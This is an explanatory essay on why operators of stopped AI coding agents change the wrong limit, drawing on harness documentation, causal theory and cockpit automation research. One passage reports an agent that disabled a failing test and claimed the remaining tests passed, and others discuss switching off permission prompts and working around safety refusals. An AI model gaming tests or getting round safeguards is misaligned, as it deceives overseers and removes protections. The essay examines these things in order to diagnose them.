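# Why human interventions on halted AI agents miss the constraint that stopped them

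## What it means to correct the wrong constraint

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps. At each step, a language model picks an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Agents can work for long stretches without supervision and can stop for many unrelated reasons, so a person who returns to a stopped agent has to find out why it stopped before any repair will work.

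Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library that processes database queries. The folder with the source code belongs to the system administrator and is read-only. The agent finds the bug and writes a fix, but the operating system blocks it from saving the file and then from changing the folder's permissions. It keeps trying variations for a long time, and each one costs a little money. The person in charge returns to find that the run has used most of its budget without changing a file, concludes that the job was bigger than it looked, and doubles the spending cap. The next attempt to save the file also fails, because the folder is still read-only. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a folder like this one in *Knowing When to Stop*, but the person who doubles the spending cap is hypothetical.

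That person is the agent's *operator*, who supervises it and can step in. The software around the model is the *harness*, which runs the tool calls, enforces limits and passes messages to the operator. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. A *constraint* is any rule, limit or condition that can stop an agent or determine what it does. The sqlparse run has at least two, the ownership of the folder and the spending cap. Only the ownership is the *binding constraint*, because changing it lets the fix go in and changing the cap does not.

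A *halt* is the point at which the agent stops making progress, which may come well before the program stops running. Here the agent halts when its write is refused, perhaps dozens of steps before the cap would have ended the run. The *stop reason* is the label or message that the software or the agent gives for a halt, and it can be true but misleading. If the operator had done nothing, the run would eventually have ended with a stop reason that named the budget, which would have correctly explained why the harness quit but not why the bug was still there.

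An *intervention* is anything the operator does to correct, resume, redirect or stop the agent. Doubling the cap was a *mistargeted intervention*, one that changes something other than the binding constraint.

### Where an agent can stop

The harness runs the model in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes the loop as follows. The model receives the prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. It responds with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model responds without calling a tool.

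That is the normal ending, but there are many others. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent software, note that production harnesses enforce step limits, cost ceilings and timeouts on top of whatever the model does. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a finished turn, a token cap, a full context window and a refusal as separate stop reasons, distinct from service errors. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds limits on turns and total tokens. Together with the permissions that stopped the sqlparse agent, these make nine layers.

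| Layer | What happens | What would let the agent go on |
|---|---|---|
| The model ends its turn | The model writes a message without requesting a tool, and control returns to the operator. | An answer or a new instruction |
| Output-token cap | A single response reaches its maximum length, counted in tokens (fragments of words), and breaks off, sometimes in the middle of a tool call. | A higher cap, or a request to continue |
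| Context window | The conversation, tool descriptions and tool results fill the space that the model can take in at once. | A shorter history |
| Turn cap | The agent has made the permitted number of passes through the loop. | A higher cap or a fresh count |
| Spending cap | The cost of the model's responses reaches a preset sum. | A higher cap or a fresh total |
| Permission rule | The harness refuses a particular tool call. | A change to that rule |
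| Operating-system permission | The operating system refuses a command that the harness let through. | Different file ownership, account rights or sandbox limits |
| Safety refusal | The model, or a classifier that screens requests and responses, declines. | A different request or model, and sometimes nothing should |
| Failure of an outside service | A server is overloaded, a connection drops or a login expires. | Time, or a repair to the service or login |

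Different components enforce these layers, so changing one does not change the others. If an operator's prompt says the agent may upload its changes to a shared code repository, a permission rule against uploading will still block it. Anthropic states that in Claude Code the harness enforces the rules, and instructions to the model affect only what the model attempts. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two layers that an operator could easily mistake for one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically do, while an approval policy determines when the agent must ask first. Turning off the approval prompts does not change the sandbox. If the sandbox is read-only, turning them off makes matters worse, because the agent still cannot edit files and can no longer ask for permission to do so.

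An operator who finds the right layer may still change the wrong rule. Claude Code checks the rules that deny an action before the rules that allow it, however specific they are. Allowing one harmless command for Amazon's cloud service therefore has no effect while a broader rule denies every command for that service. The operator may also be unable to change the broader rule, because an organisation can impose permission rules that no user or project can override.

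Some layers do not end the run, which makes them hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic explains that when the harness denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as the result of the call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The refusal that mattered may therefore appear much earlier in the record of a run that ended for some other reason. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes every turn as ending with a message to the user, whether it delivers finished work or asks a question, so a run that gave up can end in the same form as one that succeeded.

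Before the context window fills, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the agent continues working. The summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. An operator who sees the agent ignoring one of them might conclude that the wording was too weak and repeat it more firmly, but a later compaction can drop the repeated instruction too. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file whose contents the harness sends with every request.

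### Four results of a mistargeted intervention

Raising the cap in the sqlparse case had no effect, which is the mildest outcome and probably the easiest to recognise. Similarly, Codex has a feature that filters the agent's network traffic by destination, but OpenAI warns that it "does nothing" while network access is off. An operator who adds a website to the allowed destinations so that the agent can download a missing package changes nothing if access is still off. Whether an action has any effect can also depend on which of two similar-looking halts the operator faces. Switching models in Claude Code is a good remedy when one model's servers are overloaded, since Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model. It does nothing when the subscriber has used up the session allowance, since all the models share that allowance.

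In other cases the agent starts again and stops at once. Typing "continue" is a natural response to a stopped agent, and it can work against a turn cap. In a Claude Code session that accepts messages while it runs, a message still in the queue when the agent reaches the cap begins with a fresh count of turns. Spending, however, accumulates across messages, so once the agent has reached its spending cap, every later message in the conversation ends with the same result. An expired login can produce the same loop. If Claude Code could not renew the login because the disk is full, signing in again does not help, since the software has nowhere to save the new login.

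However, an agent can halt again even after the operator corrects the right constraint. Suppose the administrator gives the sqlparse agent write access, the agent saves its fix, and the tests then fail to start because a package is missing. The folder's permissions were the binding constraint, and the administrator fixed them. The missing package was a *masked constraint*, one that would have stopped the agent later if another had not stopped it first. An operator who sees only that the agent has stopped again might conclude that the first repair was wrong and reverse it.

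The third result does more harm. Suppose the operator of the sqlparse agent correctly decides that permissions are the problem, but switches off Claude Code's permission prompts instead of changing the folder's permissions. The folder still belongs to the administrator, so the operating system still refuses the write. Meanwhile, the agent can run other commands without asking, including ones that write to protected configuration folders. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers, where the agent cannot cause damage, and OpenAI marks the equivalent setting in Codex as not recommended. Smaller concessions can outlast the run that prompted them. When an operator approves a shell command with the option not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the rule and applies it to future sessions in the same repository, and nothing about the halted task will remind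 the operator to remove it.

Finally, a mistargeted intervention can appear to succeed. Claude Code retries many temporary failures up to ten times, waiting longer each time, before it shows an error. Anthropic notes that an internal server error that persists after these retries has nothing to do with the operator's prompt or settings, and that waiting a minute before trying again is often enough. But an operator who spends that minute rewriting the prompt will see the agent resume with the new wording, wrongly conclude that the old wording had stopped it, and may try the same fix at the next outage.

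In other cases, the hidden cause still needs repair. If someone tells the agent to get the sqlparse tests passing by whatever means, it might disable the failing test, as an agent did in a run that Chen and colleagues describe, and report that all the remaining tests pass. The folder would still be read-only and the bug would remain. Of the four results, this seems the worst for later diagnosis, because the halt that would have drawn attention to the cause is gone.

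### Leaving a stop in place

An agent may stay halted after its operator has looked at it even though the operator understood what stopped it. For example, the administrator may have made the sqlparse folder read-only on purpose because other programs depend on that copy, in which case the sensible course is to end the task or give the agent its own copy. An operator misses the constraint when they are mistaken about what stopped the agent. Deciding to leave the agent stopped is a separate judgement, which can be good or bad even when the operator is right about the cause. A reader can't tell from a log that shows only a halted agent whether the operator missed the constraint or chose to leave it in place, because that depends on what the operator believed and was trying to do.

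This matters most for safety stops. If every refusal that an operator declined to lift counted as a failed intervention, operators would score best by removing safeguards fastest. But lifting a refusal is not inherently improper. Anthropic advises developers to send a refused request to a different Claude model, which will usually answer it. The operator needs to know whether the refusal was correct, which starts with knowing what produced it.

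A safety component can halt an agent without having judged its action unsafe. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the operator. If the classifier is overloaded or times out, the harness withholds approval, as it does when the classifier finds an action dangerous. Anthropic describes a denial caused by an overload or timeout as a temporary failure that calls for a retry, with no change of settings. An operator who mistakes this denial for a safety judgement leaves the agent halted even though the classifier never judged the action. An operator can also make the opposite mistake, taking a real judgement for an outage and looking for a way around it.

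### The same error in older automation

People made this kind of mistake with machines long before there were AI agents, but often the machine had kept running rather than stopped. It acted against the operator's correction because the operator had not changed the rule that was driving it. For example, if a driver forgets that cruise control is on and lifts a foot from the accelerator to slow down, the car holds its speed because the stored target is controlling it. The driver has to cancel the cruise control or lower the target.

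Engineers discuss such cases in terms of modes. A *mode* is a state in which a system interprets input by a particular set of rules, so the same key or lever can do different things in different modes, as letter keys do when caps lock is on or off. In *mode confusion*, the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and acts on that belief. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The driver in the example experiences mode confusion in believing that the pedal controls the speed, and an automation surprise when the car does not slow down.

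Much of what researchers know about how operators miss the relevant constraint comes from aviation and concerns automation that was still running, so it does not transfer directly to halted software agents. In both cases, the operator is mistaken about which rule is in force. But a machine that works against a correction keeps producing evidence that something is wrong, though the operator may have only seconds to act on it. When an agent has halted, the operator usually has plenty of time but may see only its last message.

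Software agents also have modes in the literal sense. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent is meant to plan before it changes anything. Anthropic notes that if an operator has written a script to approve file edits automatically, its approvals have no effect in this mode, and the harness handles each edit as it would without the script. An operator who believes the session is in its ordinary mode will probably suspect a fault in the script and could spend an afternoon debugging it, even though it works.

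## The logic of a halt and the operator's model of it

An operator cannot change the outcome by debugging an approval script that already works. The simplest cases of this mistake involve limits the agent uses up as it works, such as money or context space, because arithmetic alone is enough to tell which repairs can help.

### The limit that runs out first

Suppose several limits apply to a run, and limit *i*, acting alone, would stop it after *T*ᵢ turns. Together, they stop the run at the smallest *T*ᵢ. Raising any other limit doesn't change when the run stops. Raising the limit with the smallest *T*ᵢ extends the run, but at most to the next-smallest value, where a different limit stops it.

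Suppose an agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000, and each turn adds 3,500, which leaves room for 51 full turns if the harness does not compact the conversation. The operator has also set a cap of 60 turns and a budget of $10, which covers 66 full turns at 15 cents each. The table shows how many turns each limit would allow on its own and the turn at which the run stops.

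| Change | Context window | Turn cap | Budget | Run stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 60 | 66 | 51 |
| Double the budget | 51 | 60 | 133 | 51 |
| Double the context window | 108 | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Double the window and the turn cap | 108 | 120 | 66 | 66 |
| Double all three | 108 | 120 | 133 | 108 |

Doubling the budget gains no turns, while doubling the context window, the right repair, gains only nine because the run then stops at the 60-turn cap, which had been a masked constraint. How far the agent gets after a repair depends on how close the next limit is, and that distance is unrelated to whether the operator found the right cause.

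A permission can be treated the same way if *T* stands for the turn at which the agent first needs the forbidden action. If the sqlparse agent first tries to save its fix in turn 8, *T* for the folder permission is 8, regardless of the budget. Only turns in which the agent makes progress count. The sqlparse agent kept trying variations long after its halt, so an operator who counts every active turn will wrongly conclude that the spending cap came first.

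The operator also assumes that the limits run down independently, which is often false. Many harnesses send the whole conversation to the model again on every turn, so later turns cost more than early ones. If the agent in the table is charged $1.50 per million tokens sent and nothing else, its first 51 turns cost $8.22, or about 16 cents each. An operator who extrapolates from that average would expect the $10 budget to last 62 turns, but it lasts 56. Doubling the context window therefore gains five turns instead of nine, because the run next stops at the budget, which looked like the loosest of the three limits.

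### Two blocks on the same action

A harder case arises when two constraints block the same action. Suppose an agent has to edit a configuration file, a permission rule in the harness denies edits to it, and the file is also read-only. The operator removes the deny rule, but the edit still fails. The operator then restores the rule and makes the file writable, and the edit fails again.

Lawyers use a *but-for test* to decide whether an act caused a harm, which it did if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives the wrong answer for the configuration file, where the deny rule and the read-only flag are the only things stopping the agent. The agent would still have halted if either one had been removed, so the test rules out both as causes. The two constraints bind jointly rather than individually, and the edit will go through only if both are changed.

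The same puzzle comes up in the study of *actual causation*, which asks what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match, where either alone would have been enough. Halpern's definition has three conditions. The supposed cause and the effect must both have happened. Changing the cause must make the effect disappear, and one may hold other facts fixed to check this, but only as they actually were. No smaller part of the cause may meet the first two conditions.

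Under this definition, the lightning and the match together caused the fire, and each is only part of a cause. Two earlier definitions, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, count each as a separate cause because they let us suppose that the match never fell and then ask what difference the lightning made. The 2015 definition is more useful to an operator because it identifies the whole set of things to change, which for the configuration file is the deny rule and the read-only flag.

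If the forest burns only when lightning and match coincide, removing either prevents the fire, so each passes the but-for test. Two conditions likewise combine to block the Codex agent that has a read-only sandbox and no approval prompts. The operator can let its edit through either by opening the sandbox or by restoring the prompts and approving the request. Restoring the prompts leaves a person to judge each exception, while opening the sandbox widens what every later command can do.

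The order of the checks complicates the configuration-file case. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, yet most people would call Suzy's throw the cause. Halpern's definition gives the same result, because if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw.

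The deny rule resembles Suzy's throw. The harness checks its rules before it passes a command to the operating system, so it refuses the command before the read-only flag can have any effect. In a detailed account, the deny rule alone caused the refusal that the agent received, and a log entry naming it would be accurate. But an operator who took that entry for a complete list of repairs would be misled, because after the deny rule is removed, the operating system will refuse the next attempt. That refusal produces a different error message, which is a sign of progress if the harness displays it.

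So the answer depends on how much of the mechanism the description includes. Halpern finds the same thing when adding variables for the mechanism to the forest-fire example. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation is right, and thinks the best test is whether it is useful. For an operator, the useful answer is a list of the changes that would let the agent continue.

### Minimal conflicts and excuses

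Optimisation researchers have methods for computing such lists, starting from a set of requirements with no solution and finding which of them conflict. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, define two kinds of set. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a group of constraints that cannot all hold together, though removing any one of them makes the rest of the group satisfiable. A *minimal correction subset* is a group whose removal makes all the remaining constraints satisfiable, where removing only part of the group would not be enough.

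The agent's task requires it to edit the configuration file, but the harness denies edits to the file, and the file is also read-only. The task therefore has two minimal conflicts, one with the deny rule and one with the read-only flag, and a correction has to remove something from each. The operator can either lift both the deny rule and the flag or drop the task, which belongs to both conflicts. Nothing in the logic favours removing the safeguards over giving up the edit, so the operator has to make that judgement.

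Liffiton and Sakallah compare reporting a single conflict to pointing at one hole to explain why a sieve leaks. Plugging that hole may leave the others open. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the same rule to contradictory statements in ordinary language, proving that deleting statements restores consistency exactly when the deletions include at least one statement from every minimal inconsistent set. If any such set survives intact, so does its contradiction. Conversely, if the remaining statements were still inconsistent, they would contain an intact minimal set, which is impossible if the deletions removed a statement from every one.

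Commercial optimisation software also reports these conflicts, and the warnings in its documentation apply to stop reasons too. Gurobi's *GRBcomputeIIS* notes that a problem may contain several minimal conflicts and that the one Gurobi returns is not necessarily the smallest. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver* describes repairing one conflict, solving again and repeating until no conflict remains, and adds that the result depends on which limits the user chose to relax. An operator who fixes a halt, resumes the agent and fixes the next halt is doing this by hand. Two operators could therefore both get the same agent running, but one could end up with a far more permissive set-up.

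A solver can check whether a repair worked by computation, but an operator has to let the agent try again. The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. This is a problem for people who analyse large industrial problems, but an agent with nine limits has only 512 combinations of limits on and off. Agents are difficult because different components enforce the limits, so no program has the full list to search.

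In AI planning, a program does have the full list. A planner receives a description of the starting situation, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) asked what a planner should report when no such sequence exists. They imagined a household robot that is told to tidy the kitchen table but is in the living room, and the kitchen door is locked. If the robot only reports failure, its owner has to guess why. It would be more helpful to report that it could do the job if the door were unlocked. They use the term *excuse* for a small change to the starting situation, such as unlocking the door, that would make the task solvable.

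The definition forbids changing any fact that contributes directly to the goal, because otherwise the robot could cheat by supposing that it has already reached its destination. A coding agent that disables a failing test cheats in a similar way, since it changes the measure of success instead of explaining what prevents success. An *acceptable* excuse also makes no unnecessary changes. If moving one key to the robot's room would be enough, an excuse that moves two keys is not acceptable.

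A *good* excuse is further back in the chain of causes. In one example, a robot must reach a room behind a locked door, and the key is in another locked room. "The door is locked" is an acceptable excuse, but the robot could unlock the door itself if it could get the key. The missing key is therefore the better excuse, because it explains the locked door but not vice versa. Similarly, suppose a software agent can't start the tests because a package is missing, but could install the package if it had network access. "The network is off" is then a better excuse than "the package is missing".

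Excuses can also be circular, as when the key to each of two rooms is locked inside the other. Göbelbecker and colleagues accept any excuse in the circle as good. To choose among good excuses, they give each changed fact a weight and call the excuse with the lowest total *perfect*. The designer sets the weights and could assign a high one to removing a safeguard.

To find excuses, the researchers gave an ordinary planner extra actions that rewrite the starting situation. The planner could use these only before its first real action, and they carried such high penalties that it used as few as possible. The researchers then took solvable tasks from planning competitions and randomly deleted facts or objects from them. A fast search, which did not guarantee the excuse with the lowest penalty, handled most of them in a few seconds, though some storage tasks took many minutes. An exact search,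 which did guarantee it, often exceeded the 30-minute limit. On a ring of 12 rooms with locked doors, the fast search took 73 seconds and found an excuse with twice the necessary penalty, while the exact search took almost 20 minutes.

This is close to what an operator would want from a halted agent, but it depends on a complete description of every action and its preconditions. Nobody has such a description for a coding agent that can run any shell command. A language model can easily write a sentence of the right form, such as "I could save the fix if the folder were writable." Unlike the planner, it has not checked that this change would be enough or that no smaller change would work.

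### The cost of guessing

With no clue to the cause, the operator can only loosen one limit after another. An agent can stop at nine layers, but two of them, a finished turn and a failed outside service, have no limit to loosen. If the cause is equally likely to be any of the other seven, and loosening the wrong limit never helps, finding the right one takes between one and seven tries, or four on average. If the operator restores nothing along the way, the agent then runs with an average of three limits loosened unnecessarily.

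Some of the seven constraints save money or space, but permission rules, operating-system permissions and safety refusals protect against harm. Under the same assumptions, the operator has a three-in-seven chance of needlessly loosening any given one of these protections. If the stop reason narrowed the candidates to two, the operator would average 1.5 tries and 0.5 needless changes.

The cost of each attempt also varies widely. If every failed attempt restarts the task and runs for 51 turns at 15 cents each, three failures cost about $23. If the operator can resume the agent at the point where it halted, a wrong guess may fail on the next tool call and cost almost nothing. When the candidates differ in likelihood or in the damage that changing them could do, it makes sense to weigh likelihood against both cost and damage in deciding which to try first. If switching off a permission rule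 would expose a company's customer records, a turn cap is worth raising first, even if the cap is the cause one time in ten and the rule is the cause three times in ten.

Putting each limit back after a failed try is a sensible precaution when a single limit caused the halt, but it makes joint causes hard to find. If a deny rule and a read-only flag both block the edit, an operator who loosens and restores the seven limits one at a time will fail seven times. There are then 21 pairs to try, and finding the right one takes 11 more tries on average, for a total of 18. An operator who leaves every limit loosened gets the agent running after about five tries, but with roughly three needless changes in place.

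Those changes need not be permanent. SAS describes a deletion filter, which removes constraints one by one to check which are necessary to a conflict. An operator can do something similar by loosening limits until the agent runs, then restoring them one at a time and keeping only the changes whose reversal stops it again. This is probably the quickest way to find a joint cause in a disposable container, but on a machine with real credentials it means running the agent with most of its safeguards off.

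### How operators come to hold a wrong model

Operators usually choose a repair based on their mental model of the agent, which is efficient when the model is right. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gaps that a person has to bridge when using any device. The *gulf of execution* is between what the person wants to achieve and the actions the device offers. The *gulf of evaluation* is between the device's state and what the person can understand from its display.

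Most mistargeted interventions seem to come from the gulf of evaluation. The operator who doubled the sqlparse budget knew how to change a cap but wrongly believed that the cap mattered. The gulf of execution can also cause them. An operator may realise that the folder's ownership is the problem but, not knowing the command to change it, switch off the permission prompts because that setting is easy to change.

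The closest studies of how such a model goes wrong come from the cockpit. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that automation surprises are most likely when three factors converge: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Their conclusion is a synthesis of their own studies, including simulator experiments with pilots, and of surveys and incident reports, so it does not measure how much each factor contributes.

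In their account, the misunderstanding typically starts well before anyone notices it. A pilot makes an entry in the wrong mode, or the automation changes mode by itself in response to an earlier input or a sensor reading. The displays may show the change, but crews generally notice the problem only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun its descent. By then they may not have enough time to recover.

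A coding agent meets the first condition almost by definition, since it is built to act without step-by-step instructions. It may take dozens of actions after a single request, and the harness makes some changes of state itself, as when it compacts the conversation. The second condition is hard to avoid when different components enforce so many limits. An operator who learned about permissions from one agent can carry over rules that do not hold for another. Whether the third condition is met varies by product, but a harness that shows only the agent's last message gives weak feedback, particularly if the relevant refusal came 40 steps earlier.

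Time pressure also makes recovery harder. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle, in which people need to process more information as a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster. A clumsy interface therefore takes the most attention when its users have the least to spare. The operator of a halted agent mostly avoids this pressure, though one supervising ten agents may not.

More time does not help an operator who sees no reason to use it. An operator who finds an agent stopped may not be surprised, because too small a budget would fully explain the halt. The log contains evidence against that explanation, but only someone who already doubts the explanation is likely to look. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know how an accident ended tend to ask how anyone could have missed the critical piece of information. The same hindsight applies here, because the refused command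 is easy to find in the log once one knows to search for it.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

Some of these gaps can be detected before anyone uses the system. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues distinguish several models of the same machine. The designers begin with a conceptual model of what it should do. The machine model describes how it behaves. The interface model contains only the information a user is expected to need. The user model is what a particular person has made of that information, and it fades with time and degrades under stress. The interface and user models each leave something out, and formal methods can check whether the omission matters.

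A television remote control shows how the check works. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes one that can operate several devices, including a television and a video recorder. Its mute button silences the sound in television mode but does nothing in recorder mode. Suppose a viewer whose model of the remote has only one state, in which mute always works, starts a film in recorder mode and presses mute when the phone rings. An analyst can draw the machine's two states and the viewer's one state as separate diagrams and follow the button press through both. The diagrams agree when the press starts from television mode, but from recorder mode only the viewer's diagram ends in silence. This mismatch is a mode confusion, and the analyst can find it without watching anyone use the remote.

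Asaf Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann turned this comparison into a systematic procedure for finding three kinds of mismatch: the user believes the machine is in a different mode from its actual one, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model, or the user expects a change the machine will not make. John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute, automated the search with a model checker, a program that explores every combination of states the two diagrams can reach. The user's diagram can be less detailed than the machine's, because it can safely merge machine states that respond in the same way to everything the user might do.

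The same procedure works on a small part of an agent harness. Suppose the harness has two stopped states, one for its cap on turns and one for its cap on spending, but displays only the word "stopped" for both. The operator believes that typing "continue" restarts a stopped agent, but the command only resets the turn count and adds no money.

| State of the harness | Display | What the operator expects after "continue" | What happens |
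|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap reached | Stopped | The agent runs | The agent runs |
| Spending cap reached | Stopped | The agent runs | The agent stops again |

The operator does not distinguish between two states that respond differently to the same input. Reading the manual would correct the operator's beliefs about the caps but would not show which cap had stopped this run. To remove the ambiguity, the harness has to display the cap that stopped the run or respond to "continue" the same way in both states.

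On a wet night, Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, then forgot about the cruise control and let the car coast down an exit ramp. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car sped into an intersection, which was fortunately empty. Andre and Degani point out that the car's controls looked the same whether the cruise control was merely switched on or was holding a stored speed that the driver had overridden. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told the two apart from the controls. They argue that the display should keep track of the machine's state so that the driver does not have to remember it.

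Barshi and colleagues find the same structure in the 737 MAX. Pulling back on the control column stops a faulty autopilot from tilting the aircraft's stabiliser to push the nose down, but has no effect on the stabiliser if an automatic system called MCAS is tilting it. A pilot who does not know which system is responsible cannot predict what pulling back will do, so the aircraft appears to behave unpredictably, although its designers could have predicted every case. An operator who types "continue" when shown only the word "stopped" is in a similar position, with far less at stake and much more time.

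These methods suit the harness well, because its caps, rules and modes are finite and its code determines how one leads to another. The language model inside it can't be captured in a comparably short diagram, because its next action depends on the whole conversation, and a small change of wording early on can alter what it does much later. An engineer can instead treat the model as a component that might do anything the harness allows. That could be enough to prove that no sequence of tool calls gets past a deny rule, but it would not explain why the agent ended its turn after 12 steps to ask a question, since the harness always allows the model to end its turn.

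The operator's model is also hard to diagram. A pilot's beliefs about an autopilot are easy to diagram because they refer to modes and buttons. Someone supervising an agent may believe that it "gave up" or "didn't understand the task". Such beliefs guide what the operator does next, but an analyst could not pair them with states of the machine.

Agents can also be unpredictable in a stronger sense than the 737 MAX was, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. The same agent with the same instructions can halt on one attempt and find another route on the next. In the example of seven equally likely causes, suppose the agent would get past the halt 30% of the time with no change, and the right repair always works. If the operator loosens one limit at random and the agent continues, the chance that this limit was the cause is only about 36%, because a wrong guess followed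 by a lucky attempt is more common than a right guess. One success is therefore poor evidence for a repair. The operator would have to run the agent several times with the limit loosened and several times with it restored, much as researchers do when they replay a recorded run with one step changed.

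## Simulator experiments on pilots who override the automation

Aircraft automation is much more predictable than a language model, so a researcher can work out in advance which corrections will take effect in a given situation, put pilots in that situation, and count how many choose a correction that works. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, did this with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. They published their account of the three factors behind automation surprises five years later.

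The experiment concerned the Flight Management System, which can steer an airliner along a route and control its speed, climb and descent. Pilots enter single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, through a panel of knobs and buttons, and whole flight plans through a keyboard and small screen. The system offers at least five ways to change altitude. Short labels on one of the main displays show which modes are active.

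Sarter and Woods built the simulated flight around problems they had found by surveying pilots and watching others train on the system. Fourteen of the 20 pilots had flown the 737-300 in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on that aircraft. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator that did not move. An instructor in the other seat acted as both copilot and air traffic controller, and an observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. The experimenters staged some events and, in quiet parts of the flight, asked what the pilot would do about others. They told the pilots not to hurry.

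Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, including aborting a takeoff and abandoning an automatic approach.

### Throttles that move forward again

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abort it at about 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The *autothrottle* moves the thrust levers, which set engine power, to reach a target. During takeoff it works as follows:

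1. The pilot pushes the levers part of the way forward and presses a button to start the takeoff mode.
2. The autothrottle moves the levers the rest of the way to takeoff thrust. The display shows "N1", the name of the engine speed that it is targeting.
3. At 64 knots, the autothrottle stops driving the levers and the display shows "THR HOLD". From then on, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

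At 40 knots the autothrottle is still in the second step. If the pilot pulls the levers back to stop the aircraft and then lets go, the autothrottle advances them again towards takeoff thrust. The same pull would work at 70 knots, but at 40 knots the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, because the active mode is the binding constraint and pulling the levers changes only their position.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked whether they would also disconnect it, three realised they had left that out. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. Sarter and Woods do not say how the other 11 replied. The remaining four pilots said from the start that they would disconnect the autothrottle, but one thought this was just standard procedure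 and did not know what would happen otherwise. So only three of the 20 gave both the right action and the reason for it without prompting.

However, the pilots only described an abort. A pilot who leaves a step out of a spoken answer may still perform it from habit, and one whose hand is on the levers might feel them move and hold them back. Some pilots made the second point after the flight. Sarter and Woods replied that a pilot who does not expect the levers to advance is unlikely to foresee the need to hold them. That seems right, but the experiment did not test it. The answers are better evidence of what the pilots understood than of how many real aborts would go wrong.

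The sample was also small, and the pilots were volunteers from one airline. Even if they had been a random sample of 737-300 pilots, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The error was common among these pilots, but we can't tell from this study how common it was elsewhere.

Time pressure does not explain the answers, because the aircraft had not started to move and nobody was rushing the pilots. Operators of halted agents are seldom rushed either, so this result is more relevant to halted agents than most cockpit research is.

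The display would have helped only a pilot who knew what its labels meant. When Sarter and Woods asked which labels would appear during the takeoff, five pilots named both "N1" and "THR HOLD", 12 named one of them, and three named neither. "N1" is an accurate label, but it does not indicate that the levers will advance again after the pilot pulls them back.

Aviation guidance tells pilots to disconnect the automation before they correct its output. The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to disconnect an autothrust system that is not working as desired, and not to override it by hand unless the aircraft's manual allows it. A crew can follow this rule without knowing which mode is active. The rule has no safe equivalent for coding agents, because disconnecting whatever is in control could mean switching off a permission rule that was working correctly.

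### Entering and leaving approach mode

In approach mode, the autopilot follows two radio beams to the runway. The localizer guides it left and right, and the glideslope guides its descent. Once the autopilot had captured both beams, Sarter and Woods asked the pilots how they would leave approach mode if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic.

The pilot can cancel the mode by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retuning a radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, three knew two of them, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one working method and at least one that would have failed. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. Five would have selected a different vertical mode and four a different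 lateral mode. Five thought it was enough to switch off either the autopilot or the flight directors.

These are reasonable guesses, because many buttons switch off when pressed twice and selecting a new mode replaces the old one in much of the system. The pilots seem to have applied a rule that works elsewhere to a mode with special exit conditions.

Sarter and Woods are inconsistent about how many pilots made such guesses. In their results section they count seven who mixed valid and ineffective methods, but in their discussion they write that 14 suggested at least one ineffective method. The totals would agree if the seven pilots who knew no working method all suggested an ineffective one, but Sarter and Woods do not confirm this. On either count, just six of the 20 pilots named only working methods.

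Some of the pilots also had trouble starting the approach. Before engaging approach mode, they had to set a lower altitude on the panel, or the system would keep the aircraft at the altitude already selected. Eight pilots (three of the six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots) skipped this step and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

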